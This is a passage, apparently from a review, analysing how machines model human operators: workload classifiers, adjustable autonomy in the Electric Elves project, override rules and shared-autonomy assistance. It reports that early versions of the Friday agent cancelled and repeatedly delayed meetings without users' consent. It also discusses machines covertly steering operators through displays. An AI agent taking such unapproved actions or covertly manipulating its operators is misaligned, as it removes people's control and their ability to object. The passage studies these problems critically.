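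The first result is misleadingly high because neighbouring windows resemble each other for reasons unrelated to workload, such as how well a sensor is attached. If one window is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the classifier can do well by recognising that part of the recording. A machine in use can learn only from earlier recordings. When Singh and colleagues trained on the first two missions and tested on the last two, most combinations of sensors and classifiers did no better than chance, and only heart data on their own gave better results.

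The best result across people, 59.8 per cent, also came from heart data. Accuracy varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the classifier would be right less than half the time for about three people in ten.

The classifier had no data from the participants in the 2022 experiment except a minute of rest recorded as a baseline before each mission, so the 57.3 per cent in the last row is probably the best guide to how well it worked for them. In the POMDP, the classifier was assumed to recognise low workload 63.6 per cent of the time and high workload 65.8 per cent of the time, an average of about 65 per cent. Singh and colleagues do not explain why this is higher than the accuracy they had reported. If it was too high, the policy relied too much on the classifier.

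### What is a 60 per cent reading worth?

A belief update can combine several weak readings into a stronger estimate. Suppose the machine considers high and low workload equally likely, and the classifier is right 60 per cent of the time in both cases. A reading of "high" multiplies the odds of high workload by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which gives a probability of 60 per cent. Three such readings multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, giving about 77 per cent. The result depends on the assumed accuracy:

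| Accuracy | After one "high" reading | After three "high" readings |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 57% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% |
| 65% | 65% | 86% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely when the readings come from the same heart a few seconds apart. A participant who is nervous throughout a mission may have a fast heartbeat even when the work is easy. More readings would then raise the probability that the machine assigns to the wrong answer. Suppose the classifier is right only 41 per cent of the time for a particular person, one standard deviation below the average. After three "high" readings, a machine set to assume 60 per cent accuracy would calculate a 77 per cent probability of high workload, when the correct figure for that person is about 25 per cent.

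Collecting enough readings also takes time. The machine needs eight more "high" readings than "low" ones before the probability of high workload exceeds 95 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, five readings give an average lead of one, so a lead of eight takes about 40 readings, or four minutes. That may be fast enough to reduce the number of picture requests during a long search, but it is far too slow for a car that has to return control to its driver within 10 seconds. This classifier would produce a single reading in that time.

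A weak reading can still improve decisions if mistakes do little harm. In the photograph example, suppose the robot thinks the operator is equally likely to be free or busy. Without a reading, it should decide alone, which is worth 3 points. With a reading that is right 60 per cent of the time, it should ask when the reading is "free" and otherwise decide alone. Asking is then worth 4 points on average, so the overall average is 3.5 points, a gain of 0.5. A perfect reading would raise the average to 6.5, so the weak one provides only a seventh of the possible gain.

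### Did the workload estimate cause the benefit?

A small gain of this kind could explain part of the improvement in the 2022 experiment, but most of it has a simpler explanation. The policy allowed the system to withhold requests that participants would otherwise have received as soon as they arrived. People with fewer requests to answer will probably feel less busy and fly better, even if the system withholds requests at random. The experiment therefore shows that the system as a whole reduced the workload participants felt, but not that estimating their workload contributed to this.

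The policy also had better information than the heart readings. It could observe how many tasks the participant was doing at once and how well they were performing, and the model treated both observations as free of error. A policy that withheld requests whenever two tasks coincided, or whenever the flying deteriorated, might have done as well. The model assumed that the policy's actions did not affect workload. It therefore predicted no reduction in workload from withholding a request, so any predicted benefit had to come from changing which tasks the participant faced.

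Another experiment could separate these explanations by adding two conditions. In one, the policy would use workload readings from a different participant, which would carry no information about the person flying. In the other, the system would withhold as many requests as the adaptive policy did, but at random times. If participants did as well in both conditions as they did with the adaptive policy, the heart sensor would not have improved their performance. Singh and colleagues do not report how many requests the policy withheld, so readers cannot use their results to make even a rough correction.

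It is also unclear how much withholding requests would harm a search. Singh and colleagues assumed the drones could support the participant, but did not include the drones' performance in the reward. In a real search, a withheld picture might show a survivor whom a drone fails to recognise. Singh and colleagues say future versions should aim to improve the whole team's performance.

The objection about fewer requests applies less to the 2016 experiment, because both of its conditions used a policy that decided when to ask. But the version with the eye tracker may still have sent fewer requests in total, as well as timing them better.

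### Monitoring the controls as well as the pilot

Newer research has tried to make workload estimates fast and accurate enough for continuous use. *One size does not fit all* (2025) reports that 12 seconds of body measurements are enough for a continuous prediction, and suggests that a system could turn on assistance whenever predicted workload exceeds a threshold.

A threshold would cause many false alarms if high workload were rare. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, workload was high half of the time. If it were high only 10 per cent of the time, and the classifier were right 60 per cent of the time in both states, then out of 100 readings it would correctly label 6 as high and wrongly label 36 as high. Only one "high" reading in seven would be right. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, half of the "high" readings would be wrong. A POMDP can allow for this if its designer knows how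 often workload is high.

In *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025) studied professional helicopter pilots in a highly realistic simulator. The pilots flew a routine reconnaissance mission and a harder medical rescue, which included an engine failure and a landing on a ship. At key moments, they rated their own workload from 0 to 100. Nine pilots took part, but faulty sensors limited the analysis to seven.

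The researchers trained a model to distinguish high from low workload ratings, using 76 features of the pilots' bodies, the controls and the helicopter's movements. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-workload moment a higher score than a randomly chosen low-workload one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

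| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Heart, breathing and gaze | 0.70 |
| Pilot's use of the controls and radio | 0.76 |
| Helicopter's movements and autopilot modes | 0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 |

Measurements of the controls and the helicopter's movements therefore predicted workload better than measurements of the pilots' bodies. The variability of the pilots' pedal and stick movements was among the most useful features. This is convenient for designers because an aircraft can record these movements with nothing attached to the pilot.

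These results are better than those of Singh and colleagues, but the test was easier in one respect, because Roques and colleagues used ratings from the same pilots for training and testing. They did not, however, use a pilot's later ratings to predict earlier ones. They also set the boundary between low and high workload separately for each pilot, based on that pilot's ratings in the first mission. The results therefore do not show how well the model would work for a new pilot, or whether a model trained on one day would still work on another, when the pilot might be tired or the sensors might sit differently. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which brain signals changed considerably within a day.

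The firefighting game that Chanel and colleagues describe gives some evidence of how well a classifier can predict the performance of new people. Participants supervised a robot that put out fires, and the classifier used their gaze, heart activity, mouse clicks and keystrokes to predict whether a mission would score high or low. Its accuracy across people was 74 per cent. The results also suggested that more automation could help low-scoring participants but hinder high-scoring ones. A machine that wrongly classified a skilled operator as struggling could therefore make the mission go worse by taking over more of the work.

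Another limitation of predicting workload from the controls is that the prediction may reflect how demanding the flight is instead of how well the pilot is coping. Landing a helicopter on a ship in bad weather requires many pedal movements, even from a pilot who finds it manageable. This may not matter for choosing when to send a message, since a difficult landing is a bad time to interrupt anyone. It matters much more for deciding whether to take control. A pilot who has lost consciousness, or who is staring at a warning and has stopped flying, may hardly move the controls, and the model could misclassify this as an easy stretch of flight.

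## Can records of past responses stand in for a model?

Records of how quickly, how well and how often an operator has responded can replace a decision model for some choices, such as how long a machine should wait for an answer. They are less useful for predicting a sudden override, because they average over occasions when the operator had different reasons to act. Their advantage over estimates of workload is that the machine can directly detect whether an answer has arrived.

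### Asking, waiting and deciding alone

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe a method of this kind that they developed for office software. Their Electric Elves project, at the University of Southern California, gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday. If a user seemed likely to be late for a meeting, Friday could delay the meeting, tell the others whether to expect the user, or ask the user what to do. The user usually knew the answer but might not reply, and meanwhile colleagues could be waiting in the meeting room.

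In the first version, Friday learned two sets of rules from a user's past choices, one for what to do and one for when to ask. When the rules required it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it was correctly applying a learned rule that took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.

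Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies. The strategy H(5)A, for example, gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that allows more time for the decision, such as delaying the meeting. Similarly, a ground robot could stop, and an aircraft with enough fuel could circle.

The value of giving the operator a time T to answer, and then letting the machine decide, is

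value = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)·[Q_M − W(T)]

Q_H and Q_M are the expected quality of the operator's and the machine's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting for a time t. P(t) describes how likely the operator is to answer at each moment, and S(T) is the probability that the operator has not answered by time T. Only Q_H, P and S describe the operator, and a designer can estimate all three from past responses.

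### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose the operator's decision is worth 10 points, the machine's is worth 6, and each second of delay costs 0.2. Suppose also that response times are exponential with a mean of μ seconds, which means that an answer is equally likely in any second, however long the machine has already waited. The value becomes

value = 6 + (4 − 0.2μ)·(1 − e^(−T/μ))

If μ is below 20, 4 − 0.2μ is positive, so every extra second of waiting has a positive expected value and the machine should wait as long as necessary. If μ is above 20, the expression is negative and the machine should decide at once.

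| Mean response time | Value of waiting for the operator | Value of deciding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 | 6 |
| 18 seconds | 6.4 | 6 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 6 |
| 25 seconds | 5 | 6 |
| 60 seconds | −2 | 6 |

A wrong estimate can therefore reverse the policy. If 25 recorded responses average 18 seconds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true mean runs from about 13 to 28 seconds, which is too wide to tell which policy is right. Near the boundary between the policies, the mistake loses few points. If the true mean is 25 seconds, for example, waiting loses one point. The loss is large if the operator has become much slower than in the recorded responses, for instance because a second alarm has gone off.

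In this example, the machine never has a reason to ask, wait a while and then give up. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the harm from delay does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, a machine that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back.

Real operators are different because the longer they are silent, the more likely they are to be away. Suppose that an operator is at the desk 80 per cent of the time and answers in 5 seconds on average, and is otherwise away and takes 300 seconds on average. The overall mean is 64 seconds, so a machine given only the mean would decide at once and score 6, since waiting indefinitely would score −2.8. A machine given the whole distribution would wait about 13 seconds, by which time a silent operator is probably away, and then decide alone, scoring about 7.7. This requires a record of the whole distribution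 of response times, not just the average, but still no information about why the operator is silent.

### Seven months with the Electric Elves

In the Electric Elves, users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation and about an hour to answer one on a handheld device. Scerri and colleagues assumed that the cost of keeping a meeting waiting grew exponentially, which gives Friday a reason to take a decision back eventually. They calculated the value of several strategies, in arbitrary units:

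| Situation | Friday decides at once | User decides, however long it takes | User, then Friday | User, then a delay, then Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user out of the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from the assumed exponential growth, and no real meeting is that important. The other columns are more informative, and show that asking first nearly triples the value when the user is in the office before a small meeting, but adds nothing when the user has left the department before a large one.

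Friday chose its actions with a Markov decision process, which works like a POMDP except that the machine can observe the whole state. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, and Friday could change its strategy when the user moved. Friday could delay a meeting at most three times. Users could forbid actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime.

In tests of the policy, Friday asked for help most often when delaying a meeting would do moderate harm. It could safely order a delay without asking if the harm was small, and could be confident that it should not order one if the harm was very large.

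Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes without the user. It never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Its remaining errors were mostly cases where it asked the user a few minutes too early.

This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people lived with the consequences for months. But the users belonged to the research group and included the system's designers, who knew how it worked and had reason to tolerate it. The team also did not test whether a simpler fix, such as blocking Friday from cancelling meetings on its own, would have prevented the same mistakes.

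In one part of the system, a simpler method did work as well. Friday agents also bid on their users' behalf to give research presentations, and another agent decided when to close the bidding. Because circumstances hardly varied from week to week, Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. On records of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other.

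The method also assumes that any answer from the user is correct. If a user asks for a 15-minute delay, Friday assumes the user will arrive 15 minutes later. A researcher usually knows when they will reach a meeting room, but a pilot who is confused about the autopilot's mode may answer quickly and wrongly. Designers could lower Q_H to allow for this, but they would need to know when the operator is likely to be confused.

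The users changed their behaviour too. Some preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting. This did no harm, but any later record of their punctuality would reflect their adjustment to Friday. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on what went wrong in the project, lists adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms among the problems its designers had not anticipated.

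### One number for the operator

Friday waits for replies to its own questions, but an operator may also take control without being asked. Banik and Hovakimyan's Flip-Team method reduces this possibility to one number, p, the probability that an override goes through. The override rule discussed earlier comes from this method.

Let V_H be the expected future cost if the human has control from the next step, and V_A the cost if the machine does. While the machine has control, the main options are:

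| Option | Expected future cost |
|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | V_A |
| The operator tries to override | p·V_H + (1 − p)·V_A + h |
| Both agree to a handover | V_H + h + a |

As before, h is the operator's cost of taking over, a is the machine's cost in a handover, and Δ = V_A − V_H is the saving from human control. An override saves pΔ − h on average and a handover saves Δ − h − a, so an override is the best option when

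h/p ≤ Δ ≤ a/(1 − p)

Below this range the machine should keep control, and above it the two should agree on a handover. The range exists only if p is at least h/(h + a). If p is lower, the machine should keep control until Δ exceeds h + a, after which a handover is best. An operator who already has control should keep it unless V_H exceeds V_A + h + a.

With the values that Banik and Hovakimyan use in their test, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the thresholds are:

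| p | Saving at which an override pays, h/p | Savings for which an override is the best option | Saving above which a handover is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | none | 0.5 |

As p falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the saving needed to justify an override rises from 0.33 to 1.5. This rise would hardly matter if the operator could always arrange an agreed handover, which is justified at a saving of 0.5 (last column). But the machine can agree to a handover only if it detects that the operator would do better. If a faulty sensor gives the machine wrong data, it will not detect this, and the operator's only option is to override. Flip-Team excludes this case by assuming that the operator and the machine have the same information.

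The published switching rule differs slightly from this comparison. For example, when p is 0.3 and Δ is 0.4, the rule requires a handover, although leaving the machine in control would result in a smaller loss.

### The Flip-Team simulation

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target altitude in three seconds. Two automatic controllers played the two sides. The "human" corrected errors quickly but at a high cost, and the machine corrected them more slowly and cheaply. The probability p was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end, and Flip-Team knew these values in advance. The averages over 1,000 runs were:

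| Strategy | Total cost | Changes of control |
|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| Human takes over whenever the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6 per cent below that of constant human control and 11 per cent below that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which its results do not support. Switching control based on the size of the error did worse than never switching, but Banik and Hovakimyan report only one error limit, and a better one might have done well.

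The simulation shows that the method can save something when a number already available to the machine describes the operator's behaviour, but it does not show that real operators can be described this way.

Calibrating p on real operators remains future work, and it may be hard because a low override rate can reflect a reliable machine rather than an inattentive operator. Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate p by counting how often the operator overrides when the machine is in control and has not offered a handover. Suppose the machine is wrong in five of 100 such cases, and an attentive operator overrides in exactly those five. The estimate of p is then 0.05, even though the operator corrected every error. Their decision rule would treat this operator as unlikely to intervene, which could trigger an alert.

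They also suggest updating the estimate during a task by giving more weight to recent moments:

new p = λ·(old p) + (1 − λ)·(1 if the operator overrides now, otherwise 0)

With λ at 0.9 and ten updates a second, one uneventful second would lower an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.17. A larger λ would slow the decline, but the estimate would still fall whenever the machine was working well.

The obvious fix is to estimate p separately for different situations, which Banik and Hovakimyan mention as an extension. The machine would then have to learn from few examples which situations call for an override. In *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version of the work, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) acknowledged that nobody can measure the true p directly and that it may depend on the situation and the time. They also suggested that p falls below 1 because the human and the machine have different goals. If so, p summarises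 the goals that the method leaves out.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A machine that shares the controls with an operator has a richer record, because every movement of the joystick is evidence of the operator's goal. Many systems start helping only after they have predicted the goal with high confidence. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is often too late, and that a robot can help usefully while several goals are still possible.

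Their robot starts with a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and updates the probability of each goal g from the operator's inputs:

P(g | inputs) ∝ P(g)·e^(−C_g)

C_g is the extra cost of the inputs so far compared with the most efficient way of reaching g. Suppose a cup and a block are equally likely goals. If a movement adds one unit more to the extra cost for the cup than for the block, the probability of the block rises to 73 per cent. After three such movements it is 95 per cent. The calculation leaves out the robot's own movements, because otherwise its drift towards a likely goal would count as evidence for that goal.

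The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. Suppose that moving forward brings the hand 8 centimetres closer to both of two cups, while turning left brings it 10 centimetres closer to the left cup and 10 further from the right. Turning left makes more progress on average only if the probability that the user wants the left cup is above 90 per cent. Until then, the robot should help by moving forward, whereas a system that waited for 90 per cent confidence would do nothing.

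The hidden goal makes this a POMDP, which is too hard to solve exactly for a moving arm. Javdani and colleagues therefore have the robot plan as if it will learn the goal at the next step. This is fast enough for 50 updates a second, but it means the robot never moves just to find out what the operator wants.

They compared the method with systems that predict a single goal first, in three experiments:

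| Task | Participants | Time to finish | Other measured effects | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object with a robot arm | 10 | Shorter | Less joystick input | Felt less in control |
| Spearing a bite of food with a robot arm | 23 | Shorter | More successes, less joystick input | Preferred the new method |
| Wrapping gifts beside a robot | 28 | Longer | Less time in collision | No clear difference |

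The feeding task shows why early help matters. The operator first had to turn the fork downwards, which meant switching joystick modes many times. The older system could not predict the goal with confidence 69 per cent of the time, and it first helped after 29.4 seconds on average. With the new method, participants finished the task in 18.5 seconds on average.

Speed alone did not determine which system participants preferred. In the first task they leaned towards the older system, though not significantly. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), an earlier paper on the method, had predicted that they would prefer the new one. One participant who had become faster with the new system said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the feeding task, a fully automatic robot was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained about not getting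 the marshmallow they wanted.

In the gift-wrapping task, the robot kept adjusting to the person and never came within 8 centimetres of their hand. This slowed the pair, who needed 65.9 seconds on average, compared with 60.6 with the system that picked a goal and stuck to it.

### What the robot assumes about its operator

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring goals does not rule out this method, because the designers supply the assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour. They assume that the operator has one fixed goal from the robot's list, moves towards it fairly efficiently, and ignores the robot's help. They also wrote the cost function by hand. It adds a constant cost for each moment spent far from the goal and a smaller cost near it, because they had noticed that people slow down there to line up the hand.

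The experiments give some reason to doubt that operators ignore the robot's help. In the first task, one participant let the robot do most of the work, corrected it only when it headed for the wrong object, and never pushed along one of the three axes. Others pushed against the robot's movements. One person may therefore move the joystick to direct the robot to a goal, while another makes the same movement to stop what it is doing, but the robot treats both as steps towards a goal.

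The assumption about the list caused a different problem. The camera sometimes got the position of a bite of food slightly wrong. When participants tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place, because its list contained no goal at the position they were aiming for. Some participants succeeded anyway. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such a struggle and help less. The cost function also ignores obstacles, so an operator who steers left around a bottle may seem to want something on the left.

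### Learning from outcomes

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained a neural network by trial and error to estimate the value of each action from the vehicle's state and the operator's input, without a list of goals or a formula for how people pursue them. The network can learn that a certain pattern of inputs tends to precede a good landing on the left without representing "left" as a goal.

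The machine does not simply take the action with the highest value, since that would leave the operator with little control. It discards the actions with low values and, from the rest, picks the one closest to what the operator did. If Q is an action's value on a scale from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best, it keeps every action with

Q ≥ 1 − α

where α sets how much freedom the operator has. Suppose that firing a lander's left engine has a value of 1, firing the main engine 0.8 and doing nothing 0.2. With α at 0.3, the machine will accept either engine but will replace "do nothing" with whichever engine command is closer to it. With α at 1, the operator has full control, and with α at 0, the machine always takes the best action.

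They tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander and four people flying a real quadrotor. The quadrotor pilots had to land on a small pad with the camera pointing at a particular object. The pilots saw only the view from the drone, which made it easy to aim the camera but hard to find the pad. The machine had the pad's location but no information about which object the pilot wanted to see. Together, pilot and machine succeeded at the task. This is a good demonstration that a machine can help without complete information about what the operator wants. Four pilots are too few to show how reliably the method works, and they present it as a proof of concept.

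The method still needs a reward that reflects the operator's goal. During training, the machine needs a signal showing whether the lander came down where the player wanted it to. The experimenter can provide this in a game, having set the target, but in an aircraft somebody would have to work out after each flight whether an override had achieved what the pilot intended. The method also assumes that the operator's input is close to a reasonable action. If a pilot pulls back when they should push forward, the acceptable action closest to their input may be the least helpful one.

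*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) reduces the need for information about the goal. Its assistant learns a correction to add to the operator's command, and its only information about the goal is a set of general constraints. For example, it can help a pilot stay in the air without information about where they want to land. It significantly improved the performance of human and simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and in flying a simulated quadrotor to a target. Such an assistant is closer to the safety filters described earlier. Like them, it can keep the vehicle safe but cannot determine which of two safe places the operator prefers.

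### The simulated pilot behind the assistant

Learning by trial and error takes more attempts than most people would sit through. Researchers therefore often train the assistant with a simulated operator first, so they still need a model of the person. Reddy and colleagues, for example, used a simulated player that had learned to land well, and made it less competent by having it repeat its previous action with a fixed probability. People make other kinds of mistakes, such as misjudging their speed or forgetting which way the vehicle is facing.

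*Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) shows how much the choice of simulated operator can matter. It compares a new assistant with those of Javdani's and Reddy's groups, using a simulated pilot who flies to a point above the landing pad and then descends. The pilot models behind the two older methods fly straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues' method did poorly with the new pilot, and the researchers could not get it to train on several randomly generated environments at once. They attribute the older methods' difficulties partly to the difference in flying style. The comparison favours the new assistant because its designers also chose the pilot, and a different pilot might have reversed the ranking. Even so, the results suggest that an assistant that supposedly has no model of its operator can still depend on how the operator flies.

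Training on many different simulated pilots would probably help, as it did for the robot that You and colleagues designed to allow for its partner's mistakes. Extending these assistants to an operator who supervises without steering would be harder. They depend on a steady stream of inputs, and a pilot monitoring an autopilot may provide none for most of a flight. When that pilot takes over, the assistant has no recent inputs from which to infer a goal, and too few records of earlier takeovers to predict what usually follows.

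## Can the machine influence an operator it cannot control?

A machine that can neither command nor predict an operator may still be able to change the operator's mind. For example, it can replace the display the operator is concentrating on with a message for a few seconds. In small experiments, most operators who saw such a message changed their course of action. The machine can do this without a model of the operator's decisions, but someone has to judge when the interruption is justified and how the operator will interpret it.

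### Why another alarm may not help

Dehais and colleagues argued in 2011 that an alarm is of little use if the operator cannot stop attending to the current task. They drew on a theory by the psychologists Michael Posner and Stanislas Dehaene that people must disengage from what they are doing before they can shift their attention and engage with something new. A conventional alarm may attract attention without helping the operator disengage. A cognitive countermeasure is meant to help the operator disengage by replacing the information they are fixed on with an explicit message.

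However, operators do notice some alarms. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, asked 30 air-traffic specialists, mostly engineers, to guide an aircraft on a large screen while acknowledging alerts elsewhere on it. They showed each of five alert designs 240 times. Participants missed 20 alerts in static red text and 21 in blinking text, but none that used larger movements, such as a pulsing yellow box around the aircraft's label. A more noticeable alarm may therefore be enough to get the attention of an operator who is merely busy.

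### Pilots who would not turn back

The idea of removing information comes from experiments with pilots. In one early test, a pilot flew to the wrong waypoint to refuel, noticed the fuel level was not rising, and concluded they had missed the spot. They kept turning back to the same waypoint until the fuel ran out, although a map in the cockpit showed where to go.

*GHOST* (Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, 2003) tested whether a countermeasure could break this kind of loop. The software compared a pilot's actions with the goals of the flight and reported a conflict only when a mismatch mattered. For example, it ignored an unusual flap setting on landing but reported poor visibility. It needed a model of the task, with limits adjusted for each pilot in an interview, but did not need to predict what the pilot would decide. An experimenter used the reports to choose the countermeasures and trigger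 them from another computer.

The pilots, whose experience ranged from 5 to 3,500 flying hours, had to fly a simulated aircraft from Toulouse-Blagnac to Francazal, where bad weather hid the runway. The safe choice was to return to Blagnac. If a pilot kept trying to land, the experimenter blanked the route display for a few seconds. Two short messages in its place warned that landing was dangerous and directed the pilot to the central display, which explained the problem and advised flying back.

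| | Pilots | Returned to Blagnac | Landed by luck | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Countermeasure | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The pilots who turned back said the countermeasure had changed their minds. Of the three who did not, two said they had carried on deliberately to test the simulator. The third had circled the airfield five times, becoming increasingly stressed, and did not notice any countermeasure.

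The wording mattered too. Pilots ignored an early message, "Don't land", because they thought it was a fault in the simulator. They obeyed at once when the message was "Fly back to Blagnac".

The results probably overstate the effect, because the two groups already differed before the countermeasure. Five of the seven unaided pilots landed or crashed after one circuit of the airfield, whereas all 12 aided pilots completed at least two circuits before the experimenter intervened. The aided pilots may have been more cautious or had more time to reconsider. The paper does not explain how the researchers assigned pilots to groups.

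### The robot explains itself

The second search-robot experiment repeated the fake battery fault that most participants in the first had failed to understand. This time, according to Dehais and colleagues, the robot's video disappeared for four seconds. The screen was blank for one second, then showed the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" for three. The video then returned, with the message on top of it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

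Mercier and colleagues report that 10 of the 12 participants returned control immediately. Another did so after 26 seconds, and the last was still steering after 50 seconds. All 12 looked at the battery icon, the mode label and the mission stage after the message appeared.

Tessier and Dehais report in their 2012 account that 9 of 11 participants complied, while the 2011 paper reports 10 of 11. According to the 2011 paper, the total is only 11 because the researchers excluded one participant whose eye-tracking data had technical problems. The two figures are compatible if the 2011 paper counts the participant who took 26 seconds as having complied.

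The two who kept steering had understood the message but thought the battery would last. They went against their instructions, but there is no way to tell whether they were wrong about the battery, because the fault was fake and the message did not give the remaining charge. In a real mission, another 26 seconds might have been enough to identify the target and still get the robot home. A message such as "must leave within 60 seconds" would have let them check their judgement. The countermeasure informed all 12 participants, so it failed at first with two only if its purpose was to make operators obey.

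### What did the work?

The 2011 paper compares the 11 participants with 12 who received only the usual alerts, 8 of whom persisted. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, or about 4 per cent if we count both participants who delayed. The paper states that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but the 2010 account describes two successive experiments. If the assignment was not random, the groups might have differed in experience or in how the researchers briefed them. The two groups' heart rates and the time they spent looking at the video did not differ significantly before the fault, which is somewhat reassuring.

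Even with random assignment, the experiment could not show which part of the countermeasure worked, because nobody received the message without losing the video. A message in the middle of the screen might have been enough on its own, since participants were already looking there. The halt may also have helped, because the robot stopped driving away for about seven seconds and participants had less to resist. There is some evidence that the blank screen itself helped, as 9 of the 11 participants looked away from the video area within the second before the message appeared, 5 of them at the battery icon.

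The robot also sent the message at the moment of the fault, before anyone had started to persist, so the experiment tested whether a countermeasure can prevent a conflict. The simulator pilots received their countermeasure after persisting for a while, and the one who had persisted longest did not notice it.

### The cost of interrupting

Hiding information can disrupt an operator who was doing the right thing. One of Imbert's designs, modelled on cognitive countermeasures, made the aircraft with the alert vibrate and darkened the rest of the radar screen for up to 20 seconds. Participants never missed the alert, but they guided their own aircraft significantly less accurately than with the pulsing box. Some complained that the design forced them to interrupt a task that might be more important than the alert. Imbert and colleagues preferred the box and would reserve the darkened screen for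 extreme emergencies.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that the operator is fixed on the wrong task, B the benefit of interrupting in that case, and C the harm of interrupting an operator who is right. The interruption is worthwhile when

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(B + C)

If B is 50 times C, as it might be when a crash is imminent, the machine should interrupt whenever p is above about 2 per cent. If B is only twice C, p must exceed 33 per cent. This fits the advice of Dehais and colleagues to use countermeasures only as a last resort, in highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed. The machine still needs an estimate of p, and the tunnelling detector described earlier could not distinguish the participant about to persist from the one about to let go.

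A gentler design leaves all the information visible. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tinted the whole screen orange-red for 0.3 seconds whenever a collision alert appeared. They tested this on 22 experienced air traffic controllers without telling them about it in advance. The controllers detected 69.4 per cent of alerts with the tint, compared with 57.9 per cent without it. Their average reaction time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds, and their performance on the main task did not change significantly.

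The benefit seems to have depended on whether the controllers understood the flash. The half who did detected 91.7 per cent of alerts when it was on. The other half detected 47 per cent and gained nothing from it. They thought that the software or the screen had failed, or that the researchers were trying to distract them. Saint-Lot and colleagues sensibly conclude that controllers need training. But the comparison doesn't prove that understanding the flash improved detection, because controllers who noticed more alerts also had more chances to work out what it meant.

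### Four kinds of influence

Machines can influence operators in ways that require very different information about them and leave them with different amounts of choice:

| What the machine does | What it needs to know or assume about the operator | Can the operator refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Informs, for example by reporting a low battery | What the operator may have missed and will understand | Yes |
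| Redirects attention, for example by hiding the video | Where the operator is looking, and whether it is the wrong place | They can reject the advice, but not the interruption |
| Withholds tasks, for example by not passing on a drone's request | How busy the operator is, and how much a delay would matter | Only if they can find out that the task exists |
| Steers covertly, for example by subtly changing a display to alter a decision | How the operator will respond to a cue without recognising its purpose | No, unless they discover it |

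Covert steering needs the most accurate model of the operator's decisions, and the machine lacks such a model. The operator can ignore or object to an open message that is wrong or badly timed, but cannot report a hidden influence that has the wrong effect, because they do not know about it.

A display meant only to inform can also steer. *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (Srinivasan and Elmqvist, 2026) describes charts that fade the data points a user has already looked at. The fading shows users what they have seen, but it also draws their attention to the other points. Any change to a display may affect attention, so a better test of covertness is whether operators can find out that the machine is influencing them and why.

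Srinivasan and Elmqvist also propose a headset that would gradually fade anything a musician stared at for too long. They have not tested it, but they expect the musician might look at the floor instead, and the headset might then fade that too. In a band they studied, the bassist looked at the leader 66 per cent of the time. The bassist needed to see the leader, so fading the leader could have made the playing worse.

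### Should a machine use "subliminal" guidance?

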